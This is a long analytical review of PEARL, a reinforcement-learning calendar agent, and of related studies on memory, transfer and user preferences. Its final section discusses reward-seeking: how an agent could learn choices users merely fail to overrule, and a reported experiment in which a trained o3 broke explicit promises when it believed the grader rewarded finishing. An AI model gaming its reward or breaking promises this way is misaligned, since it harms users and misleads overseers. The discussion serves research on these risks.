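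If neither agent's error rate rises from one quarter to the next, the first-quarter rate must be between 15% and 28% for the PEARL agent and between 29% and 36% for the SFT model. Over the year, the PEARL agent's error rate then falls by 11 to 21 points and the SFT model's by 10 to 12. The PEARL agent may therefore have learned anywhere from about as much as the SFT model to about twice as much.

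Fast early learning is plausible. In the flight task, Gemma's accuracy after Bayesian teaching rose from 57% after one choice to 76% after five, and there is no obvious reason why an agent would learn about a student at the same pace all year. But reinforcement learning on so many conflicts should also have improved the agent's first decisions, since SFT on the same data cut the average error rate to 27%. PEARL's agent therefore probably has both a better start and faster early learning. Its error rate on the first conflict would help show how much each contributes, but Li and colleagues' tables give that figure for every untrained model and for neither of the trained ones.

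### Familiar users and familiar roles

An agent may do well in a test because it was trained on data from the same users. Li and colleagues pooled the calendars of 40 users and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. They ran the final test on ten users from two organisations, but don't say whether these organisations were among the four that supplied the 40 users, or whether any of the ten users were also in the training data.

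The possible overlap between training and test users depends on how the data was split. If whole calendars were assigned to training or validation, 32 users went into training and 8 into validation, so at least two of the ten test users came from the training set or from outside the 40. If each year was first cut into series of 20 rounds and the series were assigned separately, nearly every user would appear in training. A year of 104 conflicts yields five such series, and the chance that all five of one user's series end up in validation is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The validation series had the full 104 rounds, which makes a split by calendar more likely.

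Even a test on entirely new people would involve roles the agent had seen in training. The lab in the published example has only five roles: its head, postdocs, PhD students, master's students and undergraduate assistants. If four of the 40 users share a role and one of them is in the validation set, the chance that the other three are too is 0.4%. The agent had therefore almost certainly trained on other PhD students, for example, before it was validated on one, and the same is probably true of the final test.

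This is a serious problem because the users' preferences are "role-conditioned rules", and Li and colleagues don't mention any variation between people in the same role. If there is none, then for an agent that knows what each role cares about:

P(θ | role, history) = P(θ | role)

This agent can't learn anything new about the student's priorities θ from his record, because his role already determines them and the agent can see his role. The record is useful only to an agent that hasn't yet worked out what PhD students want. Such an agent might improve over the year, but what it learned would apply equally well to any other PhD student.

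*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between two ways a language model can benefit from examples in its context window. In *task recognition*, the examples show the model which familiar task it faces, and it applies what it already knows. This works to some extent even when the answers in the examples are wrong. In *task learning*, the model learns a relationship between questions and answers that it hadn't seen before. On the paper's classification tasks, task recognition didn't improve with larger models or more examples, but task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved with more examples.

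On the calendar, an agent might recognise the student as a typical experimentalist from a few of his choices, or it might learn something specific to him, such as that he avoids every meeting with one postdoc. To tell recognition from learning, researchers could keep the student's past scheduling conflicts but mark meetings at random as his choices. An agent that only recognises the type of person should do nearly as well as before. Pan and colleagues' findings offer PEARL some support, since a long decline in errors looks more like learning than recognition. However, their models had no special training for the tasks, and PEARL's published figures don't show how long the decline lasted.

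A test that swaps users' histories can also mislead if the model has trained on those users. In the news-sorting task of Romanova and colleagues, giving the model a user's own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points for users in the training data. For other users, the improvement was 0.65 points, which could have been chance. Most of the apparent sensitivity to personal taste may have depended on the model having trained on the same users. Lin and colleagues avoided a similar problem with ORBIT by testing only on games that the agent hadn't trained on. They note that success on training games tends to level off quickly, after which it is hard to tell adaptation from memorisation.

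There are two good arguments against familiarity with the users and roles as the main explanation for PEARL's results. First, the SFT model was trained on the same users and roles but made more than twice as many errors as PEARL's agent. Second, an agent that already knew the users should have done well from January, but PEARL's agent made fewer errors later in the year. Easier conflicts in the autumn can't explain that improvement, because the untrained model didn't improve. The first argument isn't conclusive, because PEARL's agent attempted each series eight times and learned from both its failures and its successes, so it may have learned more about the roles from the same calendars.

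Keeping training users separate from test users is not difficult. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation agents, splits users into groups of 70%, 15% and 15% before anyone trains a tool on the data, and keeps all of a user's interactions in one group. *HyperHarness* (2026), a method that builds software around a frozen model to suit each user, reports results on three benchmarks with no overlap between training and test users. One has 100 training users and 223 test users. On the calendars, however, separating the users wouldn't be enough, and people in the same role would also need to have different priorities.

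The right replacement history depends on the question, too. In *PRIME* (2025), a personalised model performed best with the user's own profile, worst with a very similar user's, and in between with a very different user's. This is probably because the model follows a profile that seems relevant, even where it is slightly wrong, and relies less on one that has little to do with the question. By the stricter standard in *Less Is Personal* (2026), a user's records count as personal only if they help more than other users' records with matching content. For the biology student, the matching history would come from another PhD student who had faced much the same conflicts. If swapping it in did not lower performance, either the agent would be ignoring the student's choices or the two students would have the same priorities. In the second case, this benchmark could not show that any agent had learned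 about a person.

### The missing baselines

PEARL's agent also had better equipment than the SFT model, which had no hub and answered each conflict in one turn. Here are the average error rates for each combination of training and equipment, with error reduction rates in brackets. A dash marks a combination that Li and colleagues don't report.

| Training | One turn, no hub | Several turns, with the hub |
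|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 (−0.029) | 0.41 (0.048) |
| SFT on separate conflicts | 0.27 (0.325) | – |
| SFT on whole series | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the current round only | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, credit for later rounds | – | 0.12 (0.761) |

The top row shows that the hub and the extra turns help an untrained model only a little. If they helped the SFT model equally little, its error rate would fall from 27% to about 23%, still far above PEARL's 12%. But training could make the hub much more useful, as Li and colleagues believe, and SFT might do that as well as reinforcement learning does.

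PEARL limited SFT to separate conflicts because of its computing budget, but the entire PEARL run took only about 40 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning without the hub should need less compute, because every round would take a single turn. SFT with the hub would need examples of good notes. Researchers could get these by letting the untrained model attempt many series with the hub and keeping the most successful attempts.

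The SFT model may have had another disadvantage. During SFT, Li and colleagues left on the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, but they don't say what reasoning the example answers contained. If the examples went straight to a decision and a brief justification, SFT could have taught the model to reason less before answering.

The rewards raise the same problem, because there are no results with any part of them removed. Four more runs, or about 160 GPU hours in total, would be enough to remove each part in turn: the hub bonus, the ranking reward, the changing weights and the credit for later rounds.

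Studies of other tasks fill in parts of this table and generally support the view that a memory is of limited use until the model has trained with it. *Mem-α* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, PEARL's base model, with a memory system for long texts. The model's average score rose from 0.389 without training to 0.642 after reinforcement learning with the same memory. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that searches its memory with several tools. The full system averaged 62.7 over three benchmarks, compared with 54.1 when ordinary retrieval replaced the tools and 48.4 without reinforcement learning. On one of the three benchmarks, the score fell by only 2 points without the tools but by 27 without the training.

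*Learning to Remember* (2026) reports the two-by-two comparison that is missing for PEARL. Keeping notes helped both the trained and the untrained agent, and reinforcement learning helped both with and without notes. In the complete system, reinforcement learning added 16.2 points on average. Training the agent to write notes and answer questions in two separate stages, instead of together, lowered its score by 11.2 points. This fits the argument that an agent learns to write better notes when its training depends on how useful those notes prove.

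These experiments don't compare reinforcement learning with SFT. *MEM1* (2025) does, for an agent that has to answer several questions in one task while maintaining a compact memory. Both versions practised on tasks with two questions, and the SFT version also practised on tasks with one and three. The table shows exact-match scores, which add up over the questions in a task:

| Questions in the task | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
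|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 1.120 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 1.870 | 0.027 |
| 16 | 1.900 | 0.000 |

The SFT version collapsed on tasks much longer than those it had practised. Li and colleagues tested PEARL on series five times as long as its training series, so their missing baseline, an SFT model with the hub, might have collapsed in the same way. This is the best evidence from other work that it would have done badly. Reinforcement learning also had limits, since the score hardly rose between 8 and 16 questions. Answering factual questions is also a different skill from working out what a student wants.

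SFT and reinforcement learning can also work together. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes an agent that compresses what it has read so that it can continue in a fresh context window. Reinforcement learning after SFT gave 15% better accuracy than reinforcement learning alone, although both versions started at a similar level. The version without SFT largely stopped compressing during training. PEARL's agent had no SFT before reinforcement learning. It might have done even better if it had first been trained to imitate some good notes.

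The closest comparison in subject matter is *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which tests whether a model can infer preferences that a user never states. Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, answered 53.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 56.0% on open-ended ones. GPT-5-Chat scored lower, at 45.6% and 46.2%, as did Qwen3-4B after SFT. The GRPO training rewarded answers that fit the user rather than improvement over a year of decisions. The result supports using rewards to teach a model about preferences, but it also suggests that the rewards needn't cover a long series of decisions.

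Only one of these studies, *From Player to Master* (2026), varied the length of the training series. Its agent plays the same kind of game repeatedly and keeps notes between games. One version trained on series of two games and another on series of five, and both then played ten games in a row. The version trained on longer series did better, and its lead appeared after the first few games and kept growing. This would be expected if crediting notes with later results taught the agent to write notes that stay useful for longer. But the longer series also gave the agent practice with older notes and with more evidence, which could have helped regardless of how the notes were rewarded. The comparison between ORBIT and single-attempt training has the same weakness.

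### What the limited history rules out

The best defense of PEARL is that its errors kept falling while the visible history stayed the same length. That length was probably twenty rounds in the test, so a longer history can't explain any improvement after round 21.

It is somewhat unclear whether the limit held. In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, the history contains every earlier round. They also write of models "conditioning on growing history", and in a note beside the published example they say they supplied "the full calendar information" in training and testing. They probably mean the full details of each visible round, since the example gives only a summary. The length of the prompt supports this reading. The five events in the example take up roughly 250 tokens, so a hundred past rounds would need about 25,000. The training and validation settings limit prompts to 16,384 tokens, which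 is too few for a hundred rounds but easily enough for twenty.

If the limit held, it's still unclear how much the agent improved after round 21. On the fast-learning curve, its error rate would be about 17% at that point and would then fall to 6%. But nearly all the improvement may have come in the first quarter, while the record was still growing. The SFT model saw the same record, however, so the record's length can't explain why PEARL's agent did better.

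A shorter window would be more informative. If the agent could see only the latest round, anything it knew about the student from earlier rounds would have to come from its notes in the hub. When it can see twenty rounds, it can infer a good deal from them and may hardly need the notes.

PEARL's agent almost certainly improved during the year. On the straight-line estimate, it made about 50 errors in the 260 decisions of the first quarter and 12 in the last, a difference of about five standard errors. It probably improved by using the history, since the untrained model's results show no sign that the conflicts became easier. The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning with a place for notes produced a much better calendar agent, which also gets better with experience. It is unknown whether the agent learns about an individual or about his role. The evidence doesn't establish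 that these results require reinforcement learning or that they depend on the credit for later rounds.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A small experiment could separate these explanations by using pairs of users who are identical except for their priorities. Both users in a pair could be PhD students in the same lab who receive the same invitations, but the right event to choose in every conflict would differ between them. An agent that ignores the history would pick the first user's event with probability p and the second user's with probability q, whichever user it is serving. Its average accuracy over the pair would be (p + q)/2, which is at most 50% because p and q can't add up to more than 1. This limit holds however good the agent's habits are and however well it knows the role, so an agent that reliably does better must be using the history.

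The training calendars would need twins too, because an agent that trained on PEARL's original data might have learned to rely on roles. None of the test users should appear in training. Three agents would be enough, all based on Qwen3-4B, with the same hub, the same training calendars and the same limit on how much they can write per decision:

- PEARL as published, with credit for later rounds
- the same agent with γ = 0, so that each round earns only its own reward
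- an SFT agent that learns from whole series, including example notes

Ten pairs of test users with 104 conflicts each would give 2,080 decisions per agent, or 520 per quarter. The standard error for one quarter would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more if the users differ a lot. The possible results are easy to interpret:

| Accuracy by the last quarter | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
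| All three agents stay near 50% | PEARL's original gains came from habits and roles |
| All three rise about equally | Notes and practice are enough, whatever the training method |
| Both reinforcement-learning agents rise further than the SFT agent | Rewards help, but credit for later rounds isn't needed |
| PEARL's agent rises further than the other two | Credit for later rounds helps |

Before the last quarter, the researchers could also give each agent its twin's record and notes in place of its own user's. An agent that had been following the evidence should start making the twin's choices.

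At PEARL's scale, the two reinforcement-learning runs would take about 80 GPU hours, and SFT would probably add little to that. Repeating everything with three random seeds, to check that the differences aren't luck, would bring the total to roughly 240 GPU hours, or a little over a day on the eight GPUs that Li and colleagues used.

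## Does the ability carry over to new tasks, changing preferences and real people?

Even a clear result from that experiment would apply only to calendars, and to invented users whose priorities stay the same all year. If training gives an agent a general ability to learn about people, the agent should also cope with a new kind of decision or a user who changes his mind. An agent that has only learned a skill for one setting may fail in these cases, even if it does very well in its original test.

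### Four kinds of transfer

| What changes after training | Study | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series gets longer | Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Few errors over 104 rounds |
| The game is new | Lin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Much better than the untrained model |
| The products are new | Qiu and colleagues | Supervised | Part of the gain carried over |
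| The whole task is new | Li, Chang and Garcia | Supervised | No gain, and worse questions in one task |

The only clear failure occurred when supervised training was paired with the least similar tasks, so the table doesn't show which of the two caused it.

A longer series is probably the easiest change to handle. PEARL's agent trained on 20 rounds, or about ten weeks of conflicts, and then worked through a whole year. The conflicts in November look like those in February and the student's priorities are the same, so a good note from February still works, and the agent mainly has to avoid overwriting it. That can still be difficult, since the performance of MEM1's supervised version collapsed on tasks longer than those it had trained on. Li and colleagues also ran their validation on year-long series of 104 rounds, so they may have picked a version of the agent that happened to cope well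 with long ones. ORBIT didn't test longer series, because its agent got three attempts at each game in both training and testing.

ORBIT's two test games, Mastermind and Maze, were not used in training, but Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, which was. In both, the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. Maze has no such close match among the training games, although Minesweeper also involves a hidden map. On the third attempt, ORBIT's lead over single-attempt training was 38 percentage points in Mastermind and 10 in Maze. With only two games, the much larger benefit in the more familiar one could easily be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful about calling the ability general.

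### The failure on unrelated puzzles

Li, Chang and Garcia ran the hardest transfer test. In their three puzzles, a model has to work out hidden circuits, a user's taste in films, or a secret word. For each puzzle, they trained a model only on the other two, using 1,800 examples from each.

An early trial showed that format alone could spoil the comparison. When the researchers gave the film puzzle to the model trained on words, their program could read only 29% of its actions. They therefore put the same wrapper around every action in all three puzzles, and at least 99% of the actions were then readable.

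| New puzzle | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | All three circuits correct | 0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Circuits | Answers sufficient to identify the circuits | 45.7% | 4.7% | 99.7% |
| Films | User's best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
| Words | Average attempts | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

The small improvements for films and words could be due to chance. Training on those puzzles made the model ask much worse questions about circuits. The untrained model never solved a set of circuits, but almost half the time it had collected enough information for a perfect reasoner to solve it. After training, the model collected enough information in fewer than one case in twenty.

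Each of these models still did well on the two puzzles it had trained on. For example, the models trained on circuits solved 75% to 80% of them. On the new puzzle, however, the models often repeated themselves once a series ran longer than those in training. They did so on 39% of turns when the new puzzle was circuits and 50% when it was words.

The researchers separately tested whether models could recognise a good question, since a model might do that without being able to use the answers. They showed models a partly played puzzle and eight possible next questions, and trained them to prefer the questions with the highest expected information gain. A score of 0 means always picking the best of the eight, and 1 means always picking the worst. The trained models scored between 0.001 and 0.235 on puzzles they had practised. On circuits, the model that had practised films and words scored 0.509,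 worse than both the untrained model (0.457) and random picks (0.419). Scores on films and on words barely changed after training on the other puzzles.

Li, Chang and Garcia suspect that the model had instead learned to prefer questions with a lot of new content. Such questions are a good way to open the other two puzzles but a bad way to open the circuit puzzle, where each question sets three inputs to 0 or 1. The model's first questions there set an average of 2.47 inputs to 1, while the most informative options averaged 1.40. PEARL's critics would worry about this kind of habit, which works on tasks the model has practised but has little to do with what the model still needs to find out.

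### Why ORBIT's agent transfers and the puzzle models don't

Neither study isolates the reason, and they differ in almost every respect. The training method may explain the difference. A model that copies a teacher learns the teacher's procedure, such as writing down eight weights for a film-lover, which is useless for circuits. ORBIT's reward depends only on success, not on following a set procedure, and looking back at what went wrong helps in all five training games.

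However, an ability learned by copying a teacher can also carry over to new tasks. Qiu and colleagues trained models on flight recommendations, and the ability transferred to hotels and shopping. In all three tasks, the model recommends one of a few options and then sees which one the user chose, so the similarity of the tasks may matter more than the training method. ORBIT's games are also more alike than they seem. In each game, the agent gets three attempts and is told that the task stays the same and that it should use what it learned earlier.

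The number of training tasks may also matter. A model trained on two puzzles can do well by learning a separate procedure for each, but a shared strategy becomes more useful when there are five games. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that five is still a small number. Li, Chang and Garcia leave open whether training on a wider range of puzzles would have helped.

ORBIT and the puzzle study also differ in how much their models could reason. ORBIT's agent reasoned at length before each move. In the puzzle study's main evaluation, a model that wrote no beliefs had 32 tokens for each circuit question, enough for little more than the question itself. A model needs room to reason about an unfamiliar situation, and the puzzle models had learned to answer without it. I expect this explains a good part of the failure on circuits, but nobody has tested this.

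A fairer comparison would keep the tasks and the room to think the same and change only the training method. For instance, researchers could train one model with ORBIT's reward on its five games and another to imitate successful series from the same games, then test both on Maze and Mastermind.

PEARL's agent practised only one task, and Li and colleagues tested it only on calendars. If an agent needs varied practice to carry the ability over to new tasks, this one is unlikely to do so, even though it trained with rewards over a series. A simple test would be to give it the biology student's inbox and ask which emails he would answer first. His priorities would be the same, so an agent that had learned how to learn them should improve there too.

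### When a promotion reverses a priority

Li and colleagues write that a reliable calendar agent should "adapt when preferences evolve", but their benchmark doesn't test this because the user's preferences stay the same. They use "preference-evolving" to describe an agent whose picture of the user develops.

Suppose that by late June the agent has seen 50 conflicts between an experiment and a meeting with senior staff, and the student has gone to the experiment every time. Then he becomes the lab's manager and always goes to the meeting. An agent that weights all his past choices equally will keep choosing experiments until the new choices outnumber the old ones. That takes 50 more conflicts, or about 25 weeks, which is the middle of December. An agent that counts only the last 20 choices will switch after about ten errors.

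An agent can do much better if it expects people to change. Suppose it assumes that the student follows his current priority 90% of the time, and that there is a 1% chance before each conflict that his priority has reversed. If p is the probability that experiments came first at the last conflict, the probability q that they come first at the next one is:

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

q never rises above about 98.9%, or odds of 88 to 1, however long he keeps choosing experiments. When he first chooses a meeting, the odds fall by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), to 9.8 to 1. Allowing for another possible change then lowers q to 89.9%. A second meeting lowers q to 49.7%, so the agent switches after only two errors.

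Without the 1% allowance, the odds after 50 experiments would be 9⁵⁰ to 1, and it would take 50 meetings to cancel them out. The ideal assistant in the flight task would do worse, because a traveller who changed his mind could leave it with no candidates.

Assuming too much change is also a mistake. An agent that assumed a 10% chance of a reversal before each conflict would switch after a single meeting, and would then rearrange the student's week because of one unusual afternoon. The right assumption depends on how often people's preferences change, which an agent can learn from its training users. PEARL's training users never changed, so its agent had no incentive to doubt a note that had worked well so far. ORBIT's agent also trained in an environment where the hidden details stay the same from one attempt to the next. Adding a few promotions to the training calendars would be an easy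 remedy.

Results from benchmarks with changing preferences depend heavily on what the user says. In Liang and colleagues' online shop, the agent with notes handled changed preferences well, but its users had corrected its mistakes in detail. In HorizonBench, where users never mention the new preference, GPT-6 Astra got most of the questions about such changes wrong. None of these agents had trained with rewards over a series of decisions, so the results don't show whether such training makes an agent better or worse at adapting to changes.

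### Moods and other things a calendar doesn't record

Unlike a promotion, some of the causes that Li and colleagues list are temporary, such as fatigue, stress, tensions with colleagues or an urgent task that morning. The agent could learn about these only from the user's messages or behavior. The researchers warn that an agent can do well on their benchmark and still fail for this reason. They describe the benchmark as a controlled abstraction, not a system ready for use.

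Moods make learning harder in two ways. First, if the student goes against his usual priorities in one conflict out of ten, even an agent that knows those priorities perfectly will be wrong about 10% of the time. PEARL's average error rate of 12% would then be close to the best possible, and the estimated 5% for the last quarter would be unachievable. Second, each choice is weaker evidence of the student's priorities. The invented student always follows his principles, so an agent can safely base a note on very few examples. With a real student, a note based on so few examples might mistake the effect of a bad night's sleep for a lasting preference.

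Real people may be a good deal less consistent than that, as the volunteers in the flight study were.

### Nineteen people and an agent with notes

Mehri and colleagues tested their agent with written memory on 19 volunteers from their university, all with a background in computer science or electrical engineering. Each volunteer completed four series of three sessions, which took about an hour and a half in total. Two series involved only coding, and the other two mixed writing, maths and coding. In each pair of series, volunteers used an agent with memory for one and an agent without memory for the other.

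The researchers gave the volunteers preferences to adopt. In the coding series, for example, they had to insist on seeing pseudocode first and on a particular style for variable names. In the mixed series, the preferences were more general, such as wanting a plan before the details. Volunteers could also add preferences of their own. After each session, they rated the agent from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the third session:

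| Third session | Coding, memory | Coding, no memory | Mixed, memory | Mixed, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6.3 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Following preferences | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Remembering preferences | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Confidence in the agent | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Satisfaction | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

The median conversation with memory took 6 turns for coding and 4 for mixed tasks, compared with 10 and 8 without memory. But the agent with memory already needed 1.7 fewer turns for coding and 1.0 fewer for mixed tasks in the first session, when neither agent had anything to remember. Subtracting this initial difference leaves a gain of about 2.1 turns for coding and 1.4 for mixed tasks.

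Much of the gap in satisfaction arose because people got tired of repeating themselves. In the coding series, satisfaction rose from 3.4 to 3.9 with memory and fell from 3.8 to 2.6 without it.

Some volunteers said that the agent felt less personal when the tasks were mixed, and Mehri and colleagues conclude that carrying preferences across domains is still difficult. The results only partly support this. Memory reduced the number of turns less on mixed tasks than on coding, and in the second session it didn't reduce them at all (5.8 turns with memory and 5.7 without). But by the third session, the volunteers rated the agent with memory higher on mixed tasks than on coding, for both following and remembering preferences. The mixed series had fewer and more general preferences, which are probably easier to remember and follow, so differences between the two series can't be attributed to transfer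 alone.

Volunteers also found that the agent did better when they restated a preference than when it relied on its notes. This fits the results with simulated users, where the agent with notes needed more corrections than one given the true preferences at the start.

The study is good evidence that people notice and like an agent's memory. It is weaker evidence that the agent can learn a person's preferences, because the volunteers were acting out preferences from a list and were told to enforce them. They stated what they wanted, much as the simulated users do. They also completed all three sessions in one sitting, which left no time for anyone to change their mind. The researchers measured conversation length and opinions, so we don't know whether the volunteers ended up with better solutions.

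Human tests are still valuable because simulated users have faults too. The language model that played the users in MultiSessionCollab was so unreliable on coding tasks that Mehri and colleagues left coding out of the benchmark, so their only evidence on coding comes from the volunteers. Supervised training has been tested on real people's flight choices, but PEARL and ORBIT have not been tested with real users.

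### When the reward only stands in for the user's wishes

PEARL's reward depends on the student's hidden principles, which the researchers wrote. No such list exists for a real student, so the reward would have to come from something he does, such as leaving the agent's decision in place. He may do that because he agrees or because he is too busy to look. Training would reinforce the decision in both cases, so the agent could learn to make choices that students don't bother to overrule.

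Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs that reinforcement learning can teach a model to try to satisfy whatever scores it. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise. In the late version, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model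 Olmo 3 and couldn't, so it may not be universal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more common. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research tested preference adaptation, so whether an agent like PEARL's would learn to pursue a higher score at the student's expense remains open.

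ORBIT's results suggest that practice on varied tasks helps an agent learn in new ones. But *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about what earns reward works in every task, unlike a habit specific to one task. Researchers could check for reward-seeking in a calendar agent with the method used on o3. They would teach two copies of the agent opposite beliefs about which meetings the grader favours, give both copies one student's record, and see whether they still choose the meetings he would have chosen.
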